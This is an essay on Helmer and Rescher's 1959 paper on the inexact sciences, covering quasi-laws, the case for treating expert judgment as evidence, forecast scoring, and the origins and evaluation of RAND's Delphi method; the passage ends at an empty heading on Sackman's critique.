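# Helmer and Rescher on expert judgment in the inexact sciences

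## What is an inexact science, and can it have laws?

An inexact science is a field in which some of the reasoning is informal and some of the terms or laws are not fully precise. Medicine, engineering and most of the social sciences are examples. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, Helmer and Rescher (1959) argued that such fields can still explain and predict objectively, and that they may use methods an exact science has little need for, above all the systematic use of expert judgment. Their argument begins with laws. The leading account of science at the time held that explanation and prediction both needed general laws. Anyone defending a field without exact laws therefore had to show either that it has looser ones or that it can manage without laws, and Helmer and Rescher tried to show both.

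### A paper from RAND

Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher did this work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, whose founders wanted to keep wartime scientific expertise available to the US Air Force. RAND had to give advice on matters for which nobody had a tested theory. *Delphi technique* (McKiernan, 2007) describes RAND teams quantifying complex problems before there were precise laws on which to build a model. In *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy* (2005), Rescher recalls working with two colleagues there to estimate the human and economic damage from an all-out Soviet nuclear attack, with no past cases to learn from.

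Neither Helmer nor Rescher was hostile to formal methods. Helmer, a Berliner born in 1910, earned a doctorate in 1934 with a dissertation on the axioms of geometry, begun under the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. He earned a second doctorate in London, on a paradox in logic discovered by Bertrand Russell, who was one of his examiners. In 1937 Helmer moved to the United States, where he worked for a time as a research assistant to Rudolf Carnap, who later tried to define the support that evidence gives a theory as a logical quantity. Helmer joined RAND in 1946 as one of its first employees. Rescher, who had a Princeton doctorate at 22, arrived in May 1954 after serving in the Marine Corps and left after December 1956 to teach at a university. They did the work behind the paper in 1954–55, with the more theoretical part done off duty because Helmer had scruples about using company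 time.

RAND issued the text in 1958 as paper P-1513. *Management Science* published it in October 1959, and RAND reissued it in 1960 as report R-353. (RAND's catalogue lists the first author as Helmer-Hirschberg, the name on his Berlin dissertation.) Rescher reprinted it in his 1970 book *Scientific Explanation*, and Helmer reprinted it in a 1983 book. According to Rescher, the paper was the first statement of the theory behind the Delphi method, in which organisers question a panel of experts anonymously over several rounds.

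### Explanation by covering laws

Helmer and Rescher set out to loosen an account of science developed by close friends, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. Hempel had known Helmer since their student days in Berlin and had been Rescher's principal teacher. Oppenheim was a private scholar who had collaborated with Helmer in 1944–45. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) divided every explanation into two parts. The explanandum is a statement of what needs explaining, and the explanans is the set of statements, including general laws and particular facts, from which the explanandum can be deduced. Philosophers came to call this the covering-law model.

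One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is Galileo's law of falling bodies, which follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. Newton's law of gravitation gives the pull on a body of mass m at the Earth's surface as GMm/R², where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius and G is a constant. By Newton's second law, that pull equals m times the body's acceleration. The m cancels, so the acceleration is GM/R², about 9.8 metres per second squared, whatever the body weighs. This figure, usually written g, hardly varies near the ground, so a body that starts from rest falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, which is Galileo's law. The law and one particular fact, that someone lets go of a stone 20 metres up, together imply that the stone lands about two seconds later.

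The same deduction explains why the stone took two seconds to fall if it has already landed, and predicts that it will take two seconds if nobody has let go of it yet. Hempel and Oppenheim generalised this into the symmetry thesis, which holds that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether the event has already happened. The thesis implies that a field without strict laws can neither explain nor predict anything. Helmer and Rescher rejected the symmetry for the inexact sciences, and their case for experts relies on that rejection.

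Helmer may also have contributed to the covering-law model. Before 1948 the group had been trying to measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a general theory. According to Rescher, the measure was of little use because the evidence is always a tiny fragment of what a general theory implies, so the support always comes out close to zero. Helmer reversed the measure and asked how probable the theory makes the evidence. The best of the rival theories is then the one that makes the evidence most probable. When the evidence follows from the theory by strict deduction, that probability is 1, which is the covering-law case. Rescher was Helmer's friend and co-author and offers this as an interpretation, so it should be read with some caution. He also says that Helmer later changed his mind at RAND and came to believe that formal systems could not yield useful predictions at all.

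### Where the line runs

Helmer and Rescher called the division between exact and inexact sciences a "fiction" in the 1958 version of their paper, which is quoted in *Von Delphi zu Hyperdelphi* (Schauerte 2016), a German study of Delphi as a technique of political advice. In their view, objectivity separates science from guesswork, and by objectivity they meant "the intersubjectivity of findings independent of any one person's intuitive judgement". They thought it mattered much less whether a field could eventually become exact.

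There is some tension here, since Helmer and Rescher went on using the two labels and even claimed that explanation and prediction are related differently in the exact and inexact sciences. The most sensible reading is that they objected to making exactness a requirement for being a science. The RAND report, *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960), also draws the line in an unusual place, counting applied physical sciences such as engineering and medicine as inexact, along with most of the social sciences. An engineer designing a bridge can use Newton's mechanics but must also judge whether the soil samples are typical of the riverbed and how carefully the contractor will pour the concrete, which no theorem can settle. A physician regularly reasons with terms that have no sharp boundary, such as "moderate pain" or "poor general condition". Both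 fields would belong with physics if sciences were classified by subject matter, but the way their practitioners reason puts them with economics and political science.

This classification matters to the argument because few people think that engineering or medicine is unscientific, or that an engineer's forecast that a beam will fail is just a hunch. If those fields get by with informal reasoning and imprecise terms, then these traits alone cannot disqualify political science. That doesn't show that political science is equally sound. Engineers and physicians see many of their predictions come true or fail, and that record may explain our trust in them better than anything about the form of their reasoning.

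### Quasi-laws

According to Helmer and Rescher, the inexact sciences have quasi-laws in place of strict laws. A quasi-law is a generalisation that has exceptions but can still support explanations and predictions, provided that someone can account for each exception. In *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, Aligica and Herritt (2009) list first among Helmer's main theses the claim that social scientists may treat quasi-laws just as physicists treat the laws of nature.

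A single genuine counterexample refutes a strict universal law. A statistical law allows for exceptions, but it gives only a probability for any single case. Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain infection recover within a week. A patient who is still ill on the eighth day doesn't count against this law or need a special explanation, because the law already allows for one patient in five. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, accommodated such cases by adding an inductive mode of explanation and prediction to the deductive one. A quasi-law states what happens in the normal case without giving a rate, and anyone who relies on it must explain every exception.

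The stock example comes from naval history. Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, takes it from a page of Rescher's 1970 book that is part of the reprint of the 1959 paper. In Lange's version, only aristocrats held officers' commissions in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, there was fraud, he had distinguished himself by special gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that".

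Suppose a historian finds a lieutenant whose father kept a shop. He would refute a strict law, but with this generalisation the historian can first ask how he got his commission. Letters may show that an earl recommended him to the Admiralty. The generalisation then stands, because the exception has the same source as the rule. Aristocrats controlled the appointments, and occasionally one of them used that control on behalf of someone else. James Cook is a harder case. He was a farm labourer's son who entered the navy as a seaman in 1755 and received a commission in 1768, after years of outstanding work as a surveyor and navigator. That work wasn't gallantry, but it resembles gallantry in the respect that seems to matter, conspicuous merit in a man from the lower deck, and a historian could defend placing it under "something like that". No such defence is available for an undistinguished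 shopkeeper's son with no patron and genuine papers. A handful of such cases would be a serious problem for the generalisation, and a few dozen would refute it.

The generalisation also implies that if an unconnected and unremarkable shopkeeper's son had asked for a commission, he would not have got one. An accidental regularity does not support this kind of claim about what would have happened. If every officer on one ship happened to be left-handed, that would be no reason to think that a right-handed one would have been turned away.

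### The charge of emptiness

One objection is that a law has no content if its defenders may excuse its exceptions. John Earman and John Roberts, two philosophers of physics, raised this objection against all laws qualified by "ceteris paribus", Latin for "other things being equal". If "all Fs are G, other things being equal" means that all Fs are G, it is false, since there are exceptions, and if it means that all Fs are G except those that are not, it is trivially true. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) found no acceptable account of how such laws escape triviality. Earman and Roberts also had the practical worry that scientists who don't state a law's content before testing it can quietly change what counts as interference whenever the data contradict the law.

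One reply is that physical laws need hedges too. Galileo's law holds for the stone only if the air doesn't slow it much and nobody catches it. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, reports that Hempel himself and the philosopher Ronald Giere came to see such provisos as a grave difficulty for the view that physical laws are simply regularities. Earman and Roberts would reject the comparison. On their view, a fundamental law relates masses or charges to the force they contribute, and that relation needs no hedge. In the stone's case, the law of gravitation is true whether or not anybody catches it, and "no other forces" is a premise about the particular case. The navy generalisation has no unhedged version underneath it, or at least nobody has produced one. So the comparison with physics does not justify quasi-laws, and defending them requires an account of how a hedge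 can have content.

According to Lange's 2002 paper, a hedge has a definite meaning when its users share enough understanding of which similarities matter that comparing a new factor with standard examples can give them a compelling reason to count it, or not count it, as a disturbance. They need not agree at once, or even in the end, but their reason must not depend on first finding out whether the F in question is G. This condition rules out the trivial reading. In the naval case, the earl's letter is evidence of patronage whatever the historian thinks about the rule, and anyone could look for such a letter before knowing whether the man got his commission.

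Lange's contrasting case is a runner, Jones, who claims that he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. Jones explains that the hedge covers muddy tracks, leg injuries and the like. He then fails on a dry track in good health, and objects that the race took place on the third Sunday in March. That date is nothing like mud or an injury, so if Jones insists on the excuse, neither his hedge nor his claim has a definite meaning. Critics can detect this emptiness in particular claims, but a hedge does not by itself make a claim empty. The naval generalisation has enough content to be false, and it may well be. Many officers of the period were the sons of clergymen, merchants and other officers, and if too few of them had aristocratic patrons, no honest reading of the hedge will make the generalisation true.

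Lange answers that explicit wording does not guarantee honest testing either. A chemical law states that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random in the crystal, and so are long-chain molecules of variable length. A chemist might try to make the exceptions explicit by adding "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer". Strictly speaking, DNA is neither, though it varies for much the same reasons as both, and the wording cannot prevent chemists from calling it a polymer to protect the law. Arguments about how DNA resembles the standard cases can prevent this, and chemists can argue in the same way about whether a compound is "something like ruby".

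This seems right about meaning but is less reassuring about practice. Chemists can make and weigh as many samples as they like, so they soon find a case that a bad excuse doesn't fit. A student of revolutions or surprise attacks has only a few dozen cases, each with many peculiarities, and for nearly any failure of a generalisation, some peculiarity will look relevant after the fact. The runner's excuse is easy to reject because everyone knows roughly what slows runners down, but a young field may lack that kind of background knowledge.

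Lange also asks less of a hedged law than Helmer and Rescher, who wanted every exception explained. He wants the law to be reliable, meaning that conclusions drawn from it are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant, was useful long before anyone knew that the size of the molecules and the forces between them cause small departures from it. Its discoverers needed to know only the large disturbances. To count as a law of a field, a generalisation must also belong to a set that would have stayed reliable under any change of circumstances that is relevant to the field and consistent with the set. Ecologists who study islands have proposed that the number of species S grows with the island's area A as S = cAᶻ, where c and z are constants for a given group of species and islands. If z is 0.3, doubling the area gives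 about 23% more species. The formula would fail if the Earth had no magnetic field and cosmic rays had kept life from arising, but that doesn't count against it because island ecologists aren't concerned with that possibility. It would count heavily against the formula if it failed for an island half its present size.

By this standard, it is an open question which inexact sciences have laws. Lange leaves it open even for the islands, where there may be a few large causes, or so many of moderate size (currents, storms, predators, the shape of the archipelago) that only case-by-case study gives decent predictions. Roberts argues in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* that the social sciences have none, and adds that human affairs could still be determined, because laws of microphysics might fix every event. Helmer and Rescher therefore have a good reply to the charge that quasi-laws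 are inherently empty, but no general assurance that political science or military strategy contains any worth having.

Lange's defence also has the drawback that the content of a quasi-law depends on people who can tell relevant similarities from irrelevant ones. They see, for example, that Cook's surveys are like gallantry and that a Sunday in March is not like a muddy track. Nobody has written this skill down in full, and on Lange's view nobody could, because applying any further wording would require the same skill. Expert judgment is therefore part of what the laws of an inexact science mean, even before anyone asks an expert for a forecast.

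## Why should an expert's judgment count as evidence?

A historian who decides whether James Cook counts as an exception is judging something that has already happened. Helmer and Rescher also wanted to use experts' opinions about the future, and to use them as evidence, much as an engineer uses the reading on a gauge. The case for doing so comes down to six steps:

1. An explanation must make its conclusion credible, but a prediction need only make its conclusion more credible than the alternatives.
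2. A prediction may therefore use evidence that would not explain the event.
3. In the inexact sciences, much of this evidence is background knowledge that nobody has written down.
4. Nobody can calculate a degree of confirmation from unwritten evidence. (A degree of confirmation is the support that a body of evidence gives to a hypothesis, treated as a logical relation between the two.)
5. An expert who has the knowledge can still give the hypothesis a personal probability, which is the expert's own degree of belief in it.
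6. If the expert's earlier probabilities have fitted events well, other people have reason to treat the new one as evidence.

If 30 of the 100 balls in an urn are red and someone draws one blind, the evidence supports "it will be red" to degree 0.3, no matter who does the calculation. Nobody can calculate such a figure for whether a particular government will fall within a year, because the evidence consists of years of reading, conversations and half-remembered cases, but a specialist can still estimate the chance at, say, about 20%.

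Helmer and Rescher granted that a prediction in astronomy can be as tightly reasoned as any explanation, and denied only that every prediction has to be. A doctor's prognosis is much less certain than an astronomer's prediction, but it is a far better guide to action than guesswork or chance.

### Predicting without explaining

Suppose three candidates for an office have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. It is reasonable to predict that the first will win, although she will probably lose. If she does win, the same figures will not explain her victory by Hempel's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sums up that standard as requiring an explanation to show that the event was to be expected, either with certainty or with high probability.

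Some philosophers thought this standard too strict for explanation. Michael Scriven pointed out that only syphilis causes the form of paralysis called paresis, although few people with syphilis develop it. A doctor can therefore explain a patient's paresis by an earlier infection that would not have justified predicting it. Hempel replied that the infection alone explains the paresis no better than buying a ticket explains winning the Irish sweepstakes. If Scriven was right, the first half of step 1 is false, but the case for experts requires only that predictions don't have to meet this standard.

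The gap between steps 1 and 2 is bigger. A lower standard of support is not a different kind of evidence, and someone could accept weak predictions while insisting that they consist of weak explanations. Step 2 is better supported by the example of a falling barometer, which philosophers have argued over ever since. The falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it does not explain the storm, since low air pressure causes both. The flagpole example in the Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with a strict law. If the sun stands at 45 degrees and a pole's shadow is ten metres long, we can infer that the pole is ten metres high, but the shadow is not the reason for its height.

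Facioni (2025) recounts in *What Constitutes a "Good" Prevision?* that such cases led Hempel to split the symmetry thesis in two. He still defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he came to regard the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation as an open question. The second claim is the one that matters for experts.

Hempel tried to answer the counterexamples. Koplik spots, which are small white spots inside the cheeks, appear before the other symptoms of measles and let a doctor predict them, but nobody would say that the spots explain the fever. Hempel suggested that we may be reluctant to say so because we doubt that there is a strict law here, since a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. The same reply works for the barometer. Anyone can make one fall by pumping the air out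 of a chamber that holds it, and no storm will follow, so "storms follow falling barometers" is not a law and cannot explain anything. But Hempel also allowed that the spots would remain a usually reliable basis for prediction. He thereby conceded Helmer and Rescher's point that a generalisation too weak to explain an event can still be good enough to predict it.

Robert Lee conceded less in his 1979 thesis, *A critical analysis of the thesis of the symmetry*. He held that the barometer stops being a counterexample once we properly understand the explanatory power of "indicator laws", which connect a sign with what it indicates. Lee has a point, because a falling barometer indicates low pressure, and low pressure helps to explain the storm. But then the explanation comes from the pressure, not the barometer. A forecaster who had never heard of air pressure could use the barometer to predict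 storms just as well, but could not explain them.

Fifty years after Helmer and Rescher's paper, the philosopher Heather Douglas agreed in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that the symmetry thesis had failed, but she thought philosophers had overreacted when they stopped connecting explanation with prediction. In her view, an explanation helps people think of new predictions, which they can use to test it, even if it could not have predicted the event it explains. Someone who blames storms on low pressure will predict rain wherever the pressure drops, will sometimes be wrong, and will learn that moisture and temperature matter too. Someone who only watches the barometer cannot improve their predictions this way.

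Douglas's view is compatible with step 2 but identifies a drawback. A forecaster who cannot explain a forecast may still be right, but we have little idea how far to trust the forecast when conditions change. For example, a barometer is useless in a pressurised aircraft cabin, and only someone who knows why it works can see that in advance. A fluent explanation is no substitute for testing, however. Douglas cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that the feeling of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight. She also accepts Peter Lipton's argument that successful predictions count for more than explanations of known facts, because nobody can fudge a theory to fit a result that isn't yet known. An expert's record should therefore consist of forecasts, however well the expert can explain past events.

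### The expert as an instrument

*Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* makes the general case for steps 3 to 5. It argues that predictive arguments build up evidence without demonstrating their conclusions, and that personal, local and tacit knowledge plays a surprisingly large part in them. This may well describe how people forecast, but it doesn't yet show why anyone else should believe the result. An expert's estimate of 20% is first of all a fact about the expert's state of mind, and a sceptic could say that collecting such facts is psychology and tells us nothing about governments.

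An expert's judgment can be evidence in the same way as a barometer reading. The position of the needle is a fact about the needle, and it is evidence about the weather because the two have gone together in the past. People relied on that connection without knowing the physics behind it. Similarly, nobody else has to know how the expert reached a judgment, which is why unwritten knowledge is admissible at all, but somebody has to have compared the expert's earlier judgments with what happened. Without this requirement, step 6, the argument would admit the judgment of anyone who had strong opinions and remembered a lot.

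Helmer had proposed this kind of check years earlier, in *An Experiment in Estimation* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1947). The experiment would test how reliably the people available to RAND could predict, with two supplements on the effects of group size and of giving people more information.

Some checks on an expert's judgment are possible before the outcomes are known. A person who gives rain a 70% chance and dry weather a 50% chance is making a mistake, since the two must add up to 100%. Someone whose estimate drifts from 70% to 40% overnight without any news, or stays at 70% after strong contrary news, is not responding to evidence. Anyone who fails such tests is a poor instrument, but passing them proves little. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, compare a consistent judge to a metre rule that is 99 centimetres long and gives the same wrong measurement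 every time. In two studies of their own, they found no relation between how well people's probabilities obeyed the rules of probability and how well those probabilities matched events.

An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that jurors may consider a witness's confidence when judging the witness's accuracy. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, call the assumption behind the ruling reasonable but conclude from some forty years of research that confidence and accuracy are not closely related.

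### Scoring a record

Two obvious measures of a forecaster are reliability and calibration. Reliability is the share of cases in which the outcome the forecaster rated most probable occurred. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Both qualities are worth having, but a forecaster can score very well on both without knowing anything specific about the case at hand.

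Suppose it rains on 5 days out of 100. Forecaster A says "5% chance of rain" every day. Forecaster B says 60% on five days, and it rains on three of them. B says 2% on the other 95, and it rains on two. A always rates dry weather as more likely and is right on 95 days, for a reliability of 0.95. B is right on three of the five days and 93 of the 95, for a reliability of 0.96. A's calibration is perfect, because it rains on exactly 5% of the days to which A gives 5%. B's is nearly perfect, because it rains on 60% of the days to which B gives 60% and on 2.1% of the days to which B gives 2%.

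The Brier score separates them. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather, so lower is better:

- A: (5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²) / 100 = 0.0475
- B: (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.98² + 93 × 0.02²) / 100 = 0.0316

B's score is a third lower, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the five days on which B said 60%. The difference matters in practice. Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for £100, and rain on uncovered concrete does £400 of damage. Covering pays only when the chance of rain is above 25%. With A's forecasts, the builder never covers the concrete and loses £2,000 over the 100 days. With B's, the builder spends £500 on covers and loses £800 on the two days when rain falls on uncovered concrete, for a total of £1,300.

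B's 60% is also evidence in an exact sense. B gave that forecast for three of the five wet days and only two of the 95 dry ones, so it was 28.5 times as common before rain as before dry weather. The odds of rain on an average day are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 28.5 gives 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. A said "5%" every day, wet or dry, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind about a particular day. Anybody with the local rainfall records could issue A's forecast. An expert must be able to beat a layman who knows the climate, and high reliability and good calibration do not show this by themselves.

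The example makes it look too easy to test an expert's probabilities. Five days are far too few to establish that B's 60% really means 60%, and if one more of them had been dry, the figure would have been 40%. A weather forecaster can collect enough forecasts to check within a few years, but a strategist in the 1950s had no series of nuclear wars to learn from.

For such subjects, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher proposed a second instrument, pseudo-experimentation. This meant simulation, particularly operational gaming, in which people play commanders or governments in a conflict with set rules. The military had long used war games for training, and *War Games and Operations Research*, from 1955, presents them as a research tool from which analysts can draw predictions. A game can bring out knowledge that a questionnaire would miss. An officer who would never have thought to mention fuel may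 notice during play that his tanks are about to run out of it. But the result depends on the rules and the players' decisions, both of which come from expert judgment. A game that ends in escalation is evidence about a real crisis only to the extent that those judgments were sound, so gaming cannot replace a record of successful predictions about real events.

### Clinicians, formulas and political experts

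By the time the paper appeared, studies had already found that some experts predicted no better than simple statistical formulas. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared clinicians and counsellors with such formulas in predicting success in training, relapse into crime, recovery from mental illness and similar outcomes. The researchers checked both sets of predictions against what happened. In all but at most one of the studies, the formulas did at least as well as the professionals. Four decades later, Meehl and William Grove counted 136 comparisons. The formulas were clearly better in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were better in 8.

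The pattern extends well beyond the clinic. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout describe a formula that accounts for 83% of the variation in the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux and predicts them better than expert tasters do. They state as a general rule that formulas for social prediction are at least as reliable as human experts given the same evidence, and usually more so.

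A defender of Helmer and Rescher will object to the words "the same evidence", because their expert is supposed to have evidence that no formula contains. Meehl agreed that if a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and we know he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But extra knowledge often fails to help. In one of the studies Meehl discussed, a formula predicted students' grades from their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results and an interview with each student, but their predictions were no better. People seem to mistake minor facts for decisive ones like the broken leg.

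Philip Tetlock, another American psychologist, tested experts on the subjects that RAND cared about. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them over nearly two decades. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as more, less or about the same amount of something. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for how well they distinguished what happened from what didn't. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome one chance in three, and worse than crude rules that extrapolated recent trends. They were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and qualified their views did better than those who fitted everything to one big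 theory, but formal statistical models were more accurate than even the better group.

These findings do not refute the argument, which supports only experts whose probabilities have fitted events. Most of Tetlock's experts had never tracked their accuracy, and when he tracked it for them, it proved poor. Meehl's results mainly narrow the range of cases where the argument applies. Where there are enough similar past cases to build a formula, people no longer have to rely on a personal probability, and this is often so in medicine, one of Helmer and Rescher's own examples of an inexact science. But both men's results seriously weaken a presumption that makes the argument attractive, that people who know a subject well will generally predict it better. Whatever Tetlock's specialists knew that attentive newspaper readers did not, it barely improved their forecasts. A reputation for knowing a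 field is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting it.

Some experts do perform well. In a study that Wright and colleagues review, American weather forecasters beat the available statistical techniques for certain categories of weather. The forecasters had seen the output of those techniques, so their judgment added something to it. Bridge players, racing forecasters and forecasters of interest rates have also shown good calibration, whereas clinical psychologists and judges of maize have done badly. Wright and colleagues also found nine studies that compared experts' judgments of risk with the public's, and these gave little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

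The most important factor seems to be whether the subject lets people learn from their mistakes. A weather forecaster gets a clear answer within a day, and the forecast has no effect on the rain. But a waiter who decides that some customers look mean may give them poor service and take the small tip as proof, when the service may have caused it. A government adviser's judgment often affects the outcome too, since a warning that changes policy may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Feedback alone isn't enough, because blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week and judge the frequency of particular hands no better than anyone else, apparently because they have no reason to pay attention.

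For events in the far future, there may be no feedback. In such cases, Wright and colleagues advise making sure that the probabilities are at least consistent with one another, since nothing else can be checked. But consistency did not predict accuracy in their own studies, and a forecaster who can show only consistency has not met the condition in step 6. Success on short-range questions in the same field may help a little, but only to the extent that the distant questions require the same skill.

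## Did the Delphi method follow from the argument, and does it work?

RAND was running Delphi studies before Helmer and Rescher wrote their paper, so the method cannot have followed from the argument. McKiernan puts "Project Delphi" in the early 1950s and the philosophical paper later. A heise online history column, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, dates the first major study to November 1951, more than two years before Rescher arrived at RAND. It also traces Helmer's idea to a 1949 study of how well experts predict, by Abraham Kaplan and two RAND colleagues. The usual story reverses the order, and even *Our Future History*, from the Institute for the Future, which Helmer co-founded, dates Delphi to the late 1950s.

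The sociologist Christian Dayé divides this early history into three stages in *How to Train Your Oracle* (2018). Delphi's inventors first saw it as a technique, recast it as a scientific method a few years later, and eventually saw it as a tool. The 1959 paper fits the second stage. It offered a justification for a procedure that already existed, which may apply to some parts of the procedure better than others.

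### The bombing study

In the 1951 study, Helmer and his RAND colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American industry. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online, their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

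The report stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the experiment in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They wrote that the method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at first, but only about twice the lowest by the end. This narrowing doesn't show that the panel got any closer to the truth, because nobody has ever found out the right number. If it was 1,000, the first set of answers spanned it and the last did not, so the panel ruled out the right answer as its members came closer to agreement.

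### How a Delphi study runs

Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, set out the procedure as it stood by then:

1. The organisers send each expert the same questions privately. The questions ask for numbers, such as the year in which some technology will arrive.
2. They work out the median answer and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. They send both to everyone and invite revisions.
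3. They ask anyone whose answer still lies far from the median to justify it.
4. They circulate a summary of these reasons, collect counter-arguments, circulate those too, and ask for new estimates.
5. They report the last median as the group's answer, along with whatever spread remains.

Helmer's own account from the same year, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, has four questionnaires.

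Dalkey wanted to avoid the known faults of committees. Psychologists had found that the most talkative member tends to decide a group's opinion, and that influence over the group doesn't correlate significantly with competence. Anonymity was supposed to keep talkative members from dominating, and controlled feedback was supposed to filter out irrelevant material. Taking the median gave the group an answer without anyone having to give in.

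Helmer and Rescher's argument supports the first step of the Delphi method, asking experts for numbers, but gives no reason to hide the experts' names, show them one another's answers or question them four times. Those features depend on claims about how people behave in groups, which only experiments can support. The argument also requires someone to have compared each expert's earlier judgments with events, a step the standard procedure leaves out.

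Delphi organisers often used self-ratings instead. In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) tested a way of computing the group's answer using respondents' ratings of their own competence. Dalkey later reviewed several such experiments and found in general no significant correlation between people's self-ratings and their accuracy, though the more confident members as a group usually did slightly better than the whole group. Both findings can be true, because a relationship too weak to distinguish individuals may still affect a group average. But self-ratings are a poor substitute for a track record, and in one very thorough study the improvement appeared only when the researcher combined two kinds of self-rating.

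The median is always at least as close to the truth as the answers of half the panel. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further away, and the same holds in reverse. This is arithmetic, so it applies to the first round as much as the last, and to amateurs as much as experts. Dalkey also listed the truism that a group has at least as much misinformation available to it as any of its members.

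### Why the answers converge

Dalkey thought answers converged because of social pressure, information passing between the experts, and the experts thinking again about the question. Only the exchange of information both requires feedback and gives a reason to expect feedback to improve the answers.

Brown and Helmer's 1964 experiment helps to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of answering twice. They asked 23 people twenty questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, and gave them the usual feedback. A control group of 11 answered the same questions twice, with no feedback and no reminder of their first answers. Except on two questions, the control group converged about as much as the others, and its second answers were just as accurate. Most of the benefit seems to have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

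Feedback drew people towards the existing centre of opinion without making them more accurate, as one would expect from social pressure. In the group that received it, the middle half of the second answers fell inside the middle half of the first on all twenty questions, compared with only thirteen in the control group.

Other RAND experiments were more favourable to Delphi. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) found that where answers could be checked, accuracy tended to rise over the rounds, while most of the convergence came between the first and second. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), the organisers added a relevant fact to the usual statistical feedback. Accuracy rose significantly, and people changed more of their answers. This suggests that feedback is much more useful when it includes information about the subject than when it only reports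 what everyone else thinks.

Delphi's procedure also gives a reason to distrust convergence. Only experts whose answers are far from the median have to justify them in writing, so a busy expert can avoid the work by moving a little closer to the middle. The organisers cannot distinguish that from a change of mind. Dayé makes a similar objection. He argues that Delphi's users treat convergence between rounds as consensus, and that this is unjustified when Delphi is used as a tool, its third and still most common form. Consensus means that people hold the same view, preferably for reasons they could give, and similar numbers from seven experts may not show that.

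Helmer didn't always insist on agreement. In a 1967 paper that the Institute for the Future quotes, he accepted that a panel might split into two camps and said the exercise would still have clarified the issue. Dalkey also thought it normal for some spread in the answers to remain. Clarifying the issue is a more defensible aim than the consensus sought in the 1963 paper, but it gives up the claim that Delphi turns many opinions into one reliable answer.

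### The "Lockean" criticism

By 1974 there had been hundreds of Delphi studies, perhaps more than a thousand. In their essay collection *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) defined Delphi broadly, as a way of structuring a group's communication so that the group as a whole can deal with a complex problem. They thought Delphi, defined this way, needed a broader philosophy than Helmer and Rescher had given it. In the introduction to the book's philosophical chapters, they called the 1959 foundation "largely of a Lockean nature", after the English empiricist John Locke.

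The label comes from a scheme that Ian Mitroff and Turoff use in the same book, which sorts methods of inquiry by the philosopher they most resemble. Lockean inquiry begins with observations and treats agreement among competent observers as the sign of truth. Its rivals include Hegelian inquiry, which sets two opposed accounts of the same data against each other. On this reading, Helmer and Rescher took a forecast to be sound because the experts agreed on it.

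Helmer and Rescher's case for treating a judgment as evidence depends on the expert's past success, and agreement cannot replace it. Twenty astrologers who agree about next year still have no record of successful predictions. Helmer and Rescher did define objectivity as the "intersubjectivity" of findings, which a reader could take to mean agreement. But if they had thought agreement sufficient, they would have had no reason to ask about experts' records.

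The criticism fits Delphi in practice much better than it fits the paper. A standard Delphi study reports how closely the panel agreed but usually has no data on whether its members have been right before. Linstone and Turoff were also too generous in calling the Lockean foundation "very adequate" for forecasting technology, because engineers who have read the same journals may well agree about when a device will arrive and all be wrong.

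### Sackman's attack

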